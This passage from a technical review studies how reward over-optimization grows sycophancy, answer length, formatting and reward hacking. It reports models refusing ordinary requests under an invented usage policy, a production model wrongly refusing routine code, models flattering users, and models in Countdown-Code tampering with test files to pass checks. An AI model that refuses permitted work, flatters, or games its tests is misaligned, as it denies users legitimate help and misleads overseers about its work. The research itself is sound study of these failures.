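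Monteiro Paes and colleagues also dispute the common rule that reward grows with the square root of KL. They prove that the largest possible gain is 1/s times the sum of two divergences between the reference policy and the optimized one, one measured in each direction. This formula reduces to the square-root rule when rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution, but the rule fails when the reward has a ceiling. In the earlier example, where flattery starts at 20% and adds one unit of reward, s = 1, 2 and 4 give divergences of 0.11, 0.47 and 1.27 nats. The divergence can't exceed 1.61 nats, its value when every answer flatters.

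Some divergence is unrelated to the behavior under study. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. For example, if flattering answers always outrank candid ones, best-of-4 raises flattery from 20% to 59% with a divergence of 0.64 nats. A policy can reach 59% flattery with a divergence of as little as 0.36 nats. The other 0.27 or so comes from choosing among equally flattering answers by whatever else the reward favors.

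Proxy reward gained is a better scale than KL for comparing optimization methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and later reached a higher gold peak. The scale is specific to one reward model, however, and it stops registering further optimization once the proxy reward reaches its maximum. If a judge's highest score is 9 and the policy already scores 9, further training adds steps and perhaps divergence but can't raise the measured reward.

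Counting training steps is the easiest way to measure the dose, but step counts are the hardest measure to compare across runs. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), three models trained on the same school mathematics problems diverged from their starting points by different amounts, and the most accurate one diverged relatively little. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when reward hacking becomes dominant. The same starting model began hacking at very different steps under different training recipes, and a higher initial rate of hacking didn't reliably lead to an earlier onset. Repeated runs of one recipe can also differ, so *SimHack* predicts a distribution of onset times instead of a single step.

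An investigator can compare doses within one method, reward model and recipe, but should not treat best-of-16 and a reinforcement learning checkpoint as equal doses just because both are 1.84 nats from the reference policy.

### Later versions of the curve

True reward can also rise and then fall under DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. They measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse as the divergence kept growing.

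Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the first, so the data don't favor either formula. DPO does define an implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely an answer is under the trained model than under the reference policy. This reward's accuracy at picking the preferred answer had little or no relation to win rate, so that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a DPO run has passed its peak.

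Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes the gold curve can take under best-of-n: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady fall. The curve can also turn more than once, although their theorem rules this out for any bounded, non-negative true reward. For example, suppose gold reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy's ranking and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Average gold reward then rises from 0.101 at n = 1 to 0.112 at n = 2, falls to 0.015 at n = 10, and climbs to 0.63 at n = 1,000. A single peak is guaranteed if gold reward itself rises and then falls along the proxy's ranking, which is a plausible assumption about over-optimization.

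One practical proposal is to hedge, which means optimizing less than would maximize the proxy score. An algorithm called HedgeTune takes a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores and finds the n at which more selection stops helping. It can also tune a softer rule that favors high-scoring answers without always picking the top one. In one synthetic test, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, and hedging still improved average true reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50. With trained proxies, hedging found the peak in true reward when there was one. Some proxies' scores conflicted with the gold scores from the start, and for those the best dose was zero.

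The position of the peak also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean rule. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and K is the allowed divergence. Below about ln M nats, divergence is the limit, and more optimization helps. Above it, the data are the limit, and more optimization mostly exploits the proxy's errors. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

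To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, but ln M alone explained 99.0%, so those results establish slow growth but not its exact form. For the larger proxies, the square root was more clearly the better fit. The experiments did not include policy training or human preferences. If the rule holds more widely, the same n can be a safe dose for one reward model and an excessive dose for another, even when both have the same architecture.

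### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, omits it because a model learning to reason at length may need to move far from its starting point. Mistral removed it in *Magistral* (2025) because the policy diverged substantially anyway and keeping a copy of the reference model required computing power. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a paper on training medical models, also leaves it out of the main experiments.

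Without the penalty, s can no longer measure the dose, but KL still can. Anyone with both sets of weights can estimate it by sampling answers from the trained model and comparing their probabilities under the two models. The original reinforcement learning curves came from runs without a penalty, since Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all but one set of experiments. In that set, the penalty kept the policy from moving as far but didn't change the gold reward at any given divergence, as if training had ended sooner. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a general reason why a penalty's effect is limited, which is that it restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

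There are few measurements from current runs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that divergence grew gradually during the reinforcement learning of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, while reward rose steadily and answers became longer. Length matters because an answer's divergence is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, as much as the formula gives for best-of-60,000. Some reports give per-token figures and others give totals, so an investigator has to check which kind a report uses.

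Estimates near zero are also noisy. In a small *HuatuoGPT-3* experiment that added KL constraints, the estimated divergence ranged from −0.0125 to 0.041. A true divergence can't be negative, so differences between values this small probably mean little.

In reasoning models, a few tokens account for much of the KL divergence from the original model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares models token by token before and after reinforcement learning, and finds that divergence is largest in the opening words of the answer and drops sharply afterwards. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) finds that the tokens that diverge most are mostly those where the original model was already unsure. Total KL may therefore largely reflect how an answer begins and a few uncertain choices, and a trait that appears elsewhere could change a lot with little effect on the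 total.

Some training methods also change the model from which divergence is measured. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one worked better than a fixed or steadily weakening penalty. Each replacement resets the measured divergence to zero, and adding the divergences from each round doesn't give the total. If distances in d, the square root of the divergence, add up across rounds, as Gao and colleagues assume, four rounds of 1 nat each leave the model 16 nats from where it began. For a dose-response test, the investigator should keep the original model and measure every checkpoint against it.

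True reward still rises and then falls in training without a KL penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained three chat models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The rewards came from small judge models trained to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model that served as the gold judge. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from them while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

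### What a gold curve can miss

Each of these curves tracks a single overall score, so a fall in gold reward doesn't show whether the model has become too long-winded, too agreeable or careless with facts. An investigator studying flattery has to measure it separately at each dose, as experiments on sycophancy under best-of-n do.

The gold measure can also share the proxy's flaw. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup detects only disagreement between the proxy and the gold model, not between the gold model and what people want. This is a particular problem for sycophancy. A gold model trained on ratings like those Cheng and colleagues collected could reward flattery too, and the gold curve would keep rising as flattery grew.

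Liu and colleagues found an extreme case of this. When their small judges did reason before scoring, gold scores rose along with training scores, slowly at first and then rapidly after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. The Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal, although the curves looked like a success. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform rules didn't allow it to write essays. The gold judge gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On a separate creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the policy's answers beat Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The researchers found the exploit by reading the answers themselves.

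## Experiments that raise the dose and watch one behavior

A few studies have raised the optimization dose and measured one specific chat behavior at each step, usually sycophancy or answer length. They found no general upward trend in sycophancy. One reward model lowered one kind of sycophancy under best-of-n sampling but raised it under reinforcement learning. Two reward models also pushed the same starting model in opposite directions.

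### One reward model, two methods

Anthropic trained Claude 2, a chat model from 2023, against a reward model that had learned helpfulness from human judgments and harmlessness from AI judgments. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used this reward model to study three kinds of sycophancy:

- **Feedback sycophancy.** The user asks for comments on a text, such as an argument, and says they like it or dislike it. GPT-4 judges whether the comments are more positive than those the model gives when the user states no opinion. The score is the difference in how often this happens for liked and disliked texts.
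- **Answer sycophancy.** The score is the change in accuracy when the user adds a tentative opinion to a factual question, as in the SycophancyEval prompts.
- **Mimicry sycophancy.** The user asks for an analysis of a famous poem but names the wrong poet. The score is how often the reply repeats the wrong name without mentioning the right one.

The best-of-n test used a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. The model generated 32 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as n grew. Feedback sycophancy rose, according to Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, and they chose to study it for that reason.

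Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy throughout Claude 2's reinforcement learning, and both feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. An investigator who applied the dose-response test to mimicry would have concluded from the best-of-n results that the reward model was not responsible, and from the reinforcement learning results that it was.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. They began from different models. The reinforcement learning experiment also used Anthropic's own mix of training prompts, and a habit that earns reward on some prompts can spread to others. The doses were probably different. Best-of-32 moves a model at most 2.5 nats from where it started, while reinforcement learning often goes much further, and a trait can change direction at higher doses. Sharma and colleagues leave the question to future work.

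The reinforcement learning curve is also weaker evidence than the best-of-n curve, because it comes from one production run with no comparison run. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably supplied part of the behavior. Sharma and colleagues argue that training against a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have removed it. This argument rules out a strong penalty but doesn't show that the reward model favored sycophancy.

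They repeated the measurement on an older 52-billion-parameter assistant, which Anthropic had trained against a different reward model. This time feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend. Only feedback sycophancy rose clearly in both runs that measured it, and those runs aren't fully independent because both reward models were trained partly on the same human comparisons.

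Perez, Ringer and colleagues had already studied the 52-billion-parameter assistant in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They used multiple-choice questions in which the user first states a view on politics, philosophy or language research. In one, a doctoral student complains that private firms have too much influence over the field and asks whether the model agrees. Later researchers have reused these questions to compare training stages. Yang and colleagues found that the pretrained model scored lowest in each of the three open model families they tested. The questions measure agreement on disputed opinions, whereas answer and mimicry sycophancy involve a factual mistake, so a rise on one measure doesn't predict a rise on the other.

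### A falling curve can hide a biased reward

Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell under best-of-n, so Sharma and colleagues checked whether the reward model had any bias toward the user on those tasks. Before each conversation, they inserted an exchange in which the user asks for a truthful answer and tells the assistant to ignore the user's mistakes, and the assistant agrees. They called the reward model with this added text "non-sycophantic". Its weights were the same, but it scored each answer as a reply to someone who had asked for honesty.

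The unaltered reward model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than the altered one. Selection reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy, but by less than the available answers allowed. A falling curve therefore shows only that the selected answers were less sycophantic than the average sampled answer.

The human comparisons used to train the reward model may explain why it behaved this way. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and estimated each feature's effect on which answer people chose. Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors, but people also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A reward that favors both agreement and truth may reduce sycophancy when agreeing means stating an obvious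 error, and increase it when the user asks for an opinion of their work.

In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues used much larger doses. They collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. They instructed the helpful-only Claude 1.3 to argue persuasively for each misconception, drew 4,096 answers, and selected the best. Claude 2 judged whether the selected answer refuted the misconception.

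Selecting answers with Claude 2's reward model made them more truthful overall. On the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic at n = 4,096. An oracle that picked a truthful answer whenever there was one left about 25% sycophantic, because in those cases none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. A truthful answer was available in the other 75% of cases, but the reward model picked one in only about a third of them.

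More sampling would probably not have solved this, because the reward model was already rejecting truthful answers. But the setup may exaggerate the problem. The starting model was deceptive, so its few truthful answers may have been poor in other ways, and the reward model could have rejected them for that reason. The paper also acknowledges that some of the 266 claims may be true.

### Two reward models, one starting model

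Papadatos and Freedman kept the starting model fixed and changed the reward model. They asked OpenChat-3.5, an open-weight chat model, for feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 32. Feedback sycophancy rose with n under UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on both human and AI-generated preferences, but clearly fell under Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter one trained only on AI-generated preferences.

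They suggest that AI-generated preferences may lack some of the human bias toward agreement, although the model that generated them was itself somewhat sycophantic. Alternatively, Starling-RM may have been too small to learn the bias. The two reward models differ in both size and data, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The results with Starling-RM also conflict, like those on mimicry. Best-of-n against this reward model made OpenChat-3.5 less sycophantic. But when Starling-RM's developers used it to train OpenChat-3.5 by reinforcement learning, the resulting model, Starling-LM, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5 in its feedback on poems. Both methods started from the same model here, so a difference in starting models can't explain the conflict. The training prompts or the size of the dose could, but the increase was small and came from only 100 poems, so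 it may be noise.

Papadatos and Freedman then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize sycophantic answers from the reward model's activations. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward and repeated best-of-n. Under UltraRM, feedback sycophancy now fell with n instead of rising. This is good evidence that the reward determines the direction of the curve, but it is weak evidence about the original reward, because the same penalty also made sycophancy fall faster under Starling-RM, which had not been encouraging it.

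### Flattery through 1,000 training steps

Reinforcement learning experiments rarely have comparison runs because each run is expensive. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model small enough to train 41 times from the same starting point. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, and a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, provided the reward by grading answers from 1 to 5 against a written rubric.

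The rubrics covered 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, one rubric rewarded it and another rewarded its opposite. A neutral rubric served as a baseline. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics for the values from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy, but some of those rubrics encouraged sycophancy. The one for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

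The measured behavior was inappropriate agreement, where the model fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. Agreement with a valid claim doesn't count, so this measure is closer to exploitation than a plain count of agreement would be. It still doesn't show whether the answers got worse overall.

At step 10, inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points more common under the rubrics that rewarded a value than under their opposites. The gap grew to 1.07 points at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. After step 10 it widened by about a quarter to a third of a point per 100 steps, and it had not leveled off by step 1,000. By step 250 the gap was in the same direction for all 20 values.

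The dose clearly mattered, but the effect was small. At the end, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% under the rubrics that rewarded the values, 36.9% under their opposites and 37.9% under the neutral rubric, so most of it occurred without special encouragement. The dose was also small by industrial standards, since each run sampled 128 answers per step, or about 128,000 in all, well under 1% of Reflection's total.

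The team had also picked these 20 values because a screening procedure flagged them as likely to encourage sycophancy. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement relative to their opposites, while others, including those for intellectual objectivity and realistic expectations, reduced it. More GRPO steps therefore don't automatically make a model more agreeable, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate how often commercial training has this effect.

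### Answer length and formatting

Length is easier to study than sycophancy because a program can count it. Researchers had noticed for years that RLHF makes answers longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated whether training mainly optimized length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (conversations).

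They also repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as strong, which gives three doses counting the starting model. The table shows the average answer length in tokens.

| Dataset | Starting model | Strong penalty (s ≈ 8) | Standard penalty (s = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 120 | 230 |
| Stack | 203 | 250 | 257 |
| RLCD | 59 | 97 | 94 |

Reward rose with each increase in dose on all three datasets. Length also rose with each increase on WebGPT and Stack, but on Stack it barely changed after the first. The starting model's answers to Stack questions were already close to the length limit, which left little room to grow. On RLCD, length rose at first and then stopped. A comparison of only the two trained models would have shown a large effect of dose on length on WebGPT and almost none on Stack or RLCD.

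Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length by comparing answers from before and after training within 20-token length bands. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained within the bands, so nearly all of it came from longer answers. On RLCD, 27% remained, and on Stack, 53%.

The human and automatic preferences behind these reward models favored length only mildly. The longer answer won 56% of comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But among answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons and relied heavily on a minority of easy ones, where the longer answer usually won.

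Length is less clearly an exploited trait. Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, almost the same as with the learned reward. OpenAI models judged the comparisons in place of humans, and they may also be biased toward long answers. But training for length must have changed other qualities too, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained models. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and so pushed the models toward more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%.

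Formatting responds to optimization in a similar way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a bias in a reward model so they would know the cause of any later change. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of comparisons, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer always won. Adding list pairs equal to 0.7% of the data raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5% when the two answers were otherwise identical.

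They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using a reward model biased toward both bold text and lists. One version went through DPO once, on answers to 60,000 prompts. Another went through three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, and in each round the current model wrote new answers for the reward model to score. This second version used bold text and lists as much as the single-pass version after one round, and well above that level by the end of the third.

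Tripling the number of prompts in a single pass added little formatting, while training on new answers from the updated model added a lot. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model that keeps generating new answers can keep finding higher-scoring ones, whereas fixed pairs offer a limited range. PPO, which generates new answers during training, also produced more formatting than the single pass. The number of training examples is therefore a poor measure of dose when comparing a method that reuses old answers with one that generates new ones.

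Length could also distort the measurement of flattery if flattering answers differ in length from others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 answers from eight models to the kind of Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used. Answers that endorsed the post's writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a reward for length alone might reduce this kind of flattery. When the models gave only a verdict on who was at fault, endorsement had no reliable link with length.

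They also trained a small Llama model for 600 steps with length penalties of different strengths. This varies the reward rather than the amount of optimization, but it shows what else changes with length. From no penalty to the strongest one, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model expressed more confidence in its answers. Sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty meant to correct the reward caused the lower accuracy and higher confidence.

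### Why the results don't transfer

The best-of-n experiments give causal evidence that surveys of released models can't, because the investigator sets n. This evidence applies only to one reward model, one starting model and one set of prompts. Reinforcement learning experiments support an equally firm conclusion only if they include comparison runs like those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

The curve is specific to this combination because, as Shapira and colleagues showed, its direction depends on how the reward and the trait vary together across the starting model's answers. Changing the reward model can reverse that direction, as happened with UltraRM and Starling-RM for feedback sycophancy and in Singhal and colleagues' experiment on length. Singhal and colleagues retrained the Stack reward model on comparisons in which longer and shorter answers won equally often. PPO against the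 original reward model had lengthened answers from 203 tokens to 257, but PPO against the new one shortened them to 148. The judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time.

Reward models could easily differ in this way in practice, because the preference data behind them differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the answers in three public datasets of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers from competing models, people responding to mistaken moral or interpersonal claims preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, the difference was −2.3 points. The team didn't train models on these labels, but a reward model trained on the Chatbot Arena data would be more likely to encourage flattery on such claims.

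Changing the starting model can matter just as much. Lamparth and colleagues construct a mathematical example in which four starting models are trained with the same reward and the same correction to it. The correction raises the trained model's true reward for some starting models and lowers it for others, and no test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers can reveal which will happen. They recommend checking any such correction by optimizing at least two starting models from different families. The same check would be useful for a dose-response curve, since a rise measured with only one starting model may depend on the answers that model happened to give.

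## Intended, copied and incidental traits that also grow

In the dose-response test, a rise in flattery is evidence of reward exploitation only if traits with other origins stay flat over the same doses of optimization, and often they don't. Traits that developers reward on purpose grow by the same mechanism as exploits. Habits that a model copied from its training text can also become more common, and some traits grow merely because they accompany good answers.

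### Traits that developers reward on purpose

Sometimes the intended trait is the reward itself. Suppose developers want a model to respect length limits, and a program gives each answer 1 point if it keeps to the limit and 0 if it doesn't. In the idealized model, which reweights answers exponentially by reward, the slope of a trait's curve is the trait's covariance with the reward. Here the trait and the reward are the same quantity, so the slope is its variance, which is never negative. On any one prompt, compliance can therefore only rise with the dose, and it levels off when every answer complies. An investigator who used instruction following as a comparison trait, expecting it to stay flat, would see it rise with the dose as an exploit does.

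Refusals also rise if the reward favors them, but whether a refusal is intended depends on the request. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a tool that searches for prompts on which chat models misapply a normal behavior. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a routine PHP function for buying vouchers and warned the user that the request was probably illegal. Murray and colleagues attributed this to financial words such as "invoice". In the earlier experiment with small judge models, refusing ordinary requests was the exploit. A single curve for all refusals would mix these cases with refusals the developers wanted, so an investigator should plot refusals of dangerous and harmless requests separately.

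### Answer length in reasoning models

Answer length in reasoning models is harder to classify. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning first. Over thousands of steps, accuracy, an intended trait, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The answers also became steadily longer, although nobody had set out to reward length. Many researchers took the extra length as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

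Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of this growth to the training objective. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore receives a push of −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 per token if it has 1,000. As a result, training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favors short ones. PPO's formula contains no such division, but the team found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked.

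To measure the effect, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with standard GRPO and with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by length or by the standard deviation. Length rose with reward in both runs. Under standard GRPO it kept growing after the gains in reward slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO restrained it. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test benchmarks were also much shorter, with no loss of reasoning performance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this account with a simpler fine-tuning method that has the same length bias. With this method, training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone.

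This comparison doesn't show how much of R1-Zero's own growth came from the bias, because the team didn't retrain that model. It also doesn't show whether the remaining growth helps. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which wrote phrases like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that answers with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

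The reward in this case checked only the final answer, and part of the trait's growth came from how the algorithm divided credit for that answer. The trait kept growing after the reward had stalled, which looks like a classic exploit, so an investigator might have blamed the reward and corrected the wrong part of the training code.

### Copied habits that training concentrates

Imitated traits should stay flat if the reward doesn't depend on them. Testing this requires knowing what the model copied, and most developers don't disclose their pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical text. The text included three sets of worked problems with recognizable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as code, each in its own distinctive style, while OpenMathInstruct2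 gives them in ordinary language. They then trained the models with PPO on grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The reward did not depend on format, but each model soon settled on one format and largely dropped the others. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM code within its first pass through the problems. With a KL penalty ten times as large, it kept some answers in ordinary language and reached similar accuracy. The format therefore changed with the optimization dose, as an exploit would.

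The winning format was usually the one that gave the most accurate answers at the start, so in most runs the reward favored it indirectly. It wasn't always the most common one. In one run, 62% of the initial answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, yet TinyGSM took over. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining produced a similar initial mix of answers, but this time OpenMathInstruct1 took over, even though TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. Accuracy after training was lower than in the first run. The winning format also depended on model size. With the same pretraining data, the 1-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language.

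Training even made small habits more uniform. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model on TinyGSM alone. Before reinforcement learning, it mixed two kinds of quotation mark around the comments that describe its code, but by the end it used one kind consistently. The choice can't affect whether the answer is right, so this is a nearly pure case of a copied trait growing without a reward gap. Geodesic's toy model, in which the more common of two equally rewarded answers becomes even more common, may explain this.

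Formatting may be especially prone to such changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features during training and found small, gradual changes, concentrated in formatting features in the later layers. Adjusting those features directly, without reinforcement learning, recovered about 80% of the gain from training. This makes a formatting habit a risky choice when the test needs a trait that stays flat.

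### Growth under a reward with no information

A random reward has no covariance with any trait on average, so in the idealized model every curve should be flat. But when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing out a program without running it, and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* reports that the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

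The paper explains this by clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, training stops pushing up a token with probability 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Habits that are already common could therefore grow even when the reward carries no information about them.

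Researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes the question as open and presents two alternatives. The first is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The second is that strong models of any family gain from random rewards, and that the clipping effect is too small to act as a signal.

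Part of the gain in accuracy may also come from measuring the starting accuracy too low. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69% of MATH-500 when given only the question, 51% with Qwen's own prompt template, and none with the template from the R1-Zero work. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) likewise concludes that tests with the chat template probably understate the model's initial accuracy. In any dose-response curve, if the prompt format suppresses a trait at dose zero, training can appear to create the trait when it only restores it.

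Training can also make the same habit less common. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reasoned in code less often on logic puzzles after training with correct rewards, and cites earlier work that found the same in mathematics. Random rewards and rewards for format had no significant effect on the puzzles. This copied trait thus moved in opposite directions in two related models, so an investigator can't assume its direction in advance. Repeating the run with a random reward is a useful negative control, because any trait that grows in that run does so without information from the reward.

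### Habits from fine-tuning examples

Models also copy habits from their supervised fine-tuning data. Murray and colleagues studied this in Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 whose developers released all the training data. More than 100,000 of its fine-tuning examples contain the phrase "I hope it is correct", typically after a two-part mathematics problem, and the finished model often repeats it. Models that the team fine-tuned on data without the phrase never used it, which confirms imitation more directly than a flat dose-response curve could.

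They then followed three other learned habits through Tülu 3's later training. The model gave short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, left out the usual introduction when asked to "Write a Python function", and used a particular type of solution when a mathematics question had an elaborate framing. For each habit, the team compared prompts with and without the trigger at the end of SFT, DPO and RLVR. The habits strengthened or weakened with no clear pattern, but they generally persisted. One checkpoint per stage gives only a weak dose series, but these results contradict the expectation that copied traits stay flat.

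Tülu 3 had learned to use sympy, a Python library for algebra, although it couldn't run Python and had to make up the output. Adding mathematical typesetting commands to the questions increased this behavior by 50% and lowered accuracy. Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewarded only correct answers, which should have removed the habit, but the link between typesetting commands and sympy use persisted.

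A copied habit can also become an exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle as two files, one for the solution and one for the test that checks it. The model can write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target number, or tamper with the files so that the test passes anyway. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

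Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, only two learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During the reinforcement learning that followed, however, several learned to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually did so in 96% of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B had the same fine-tuning but continued to solve the puzzles honestly.

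The investigator would be right to blame the reward here, because tampering increases it. But removing the roughly 190 cheating examples before fine-tuning, without changing the reward, kept cheating near zero and let Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reach a true reward of about 0.78, the highest of any condition. The model both imitated the examples and exploited the reward, and correcting either the data or the reward would have helped. The dose-response test assumes that an investigator can classify a trait as either imitated or exploited.

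How the models cheated was a better clue to the origin of the cheating than the curve was. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen cheating examples, almost always rewrote the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number to one it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a specific method as well as a willingness to cheat, though the two models also differ in size.

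### Deriving the Price equation

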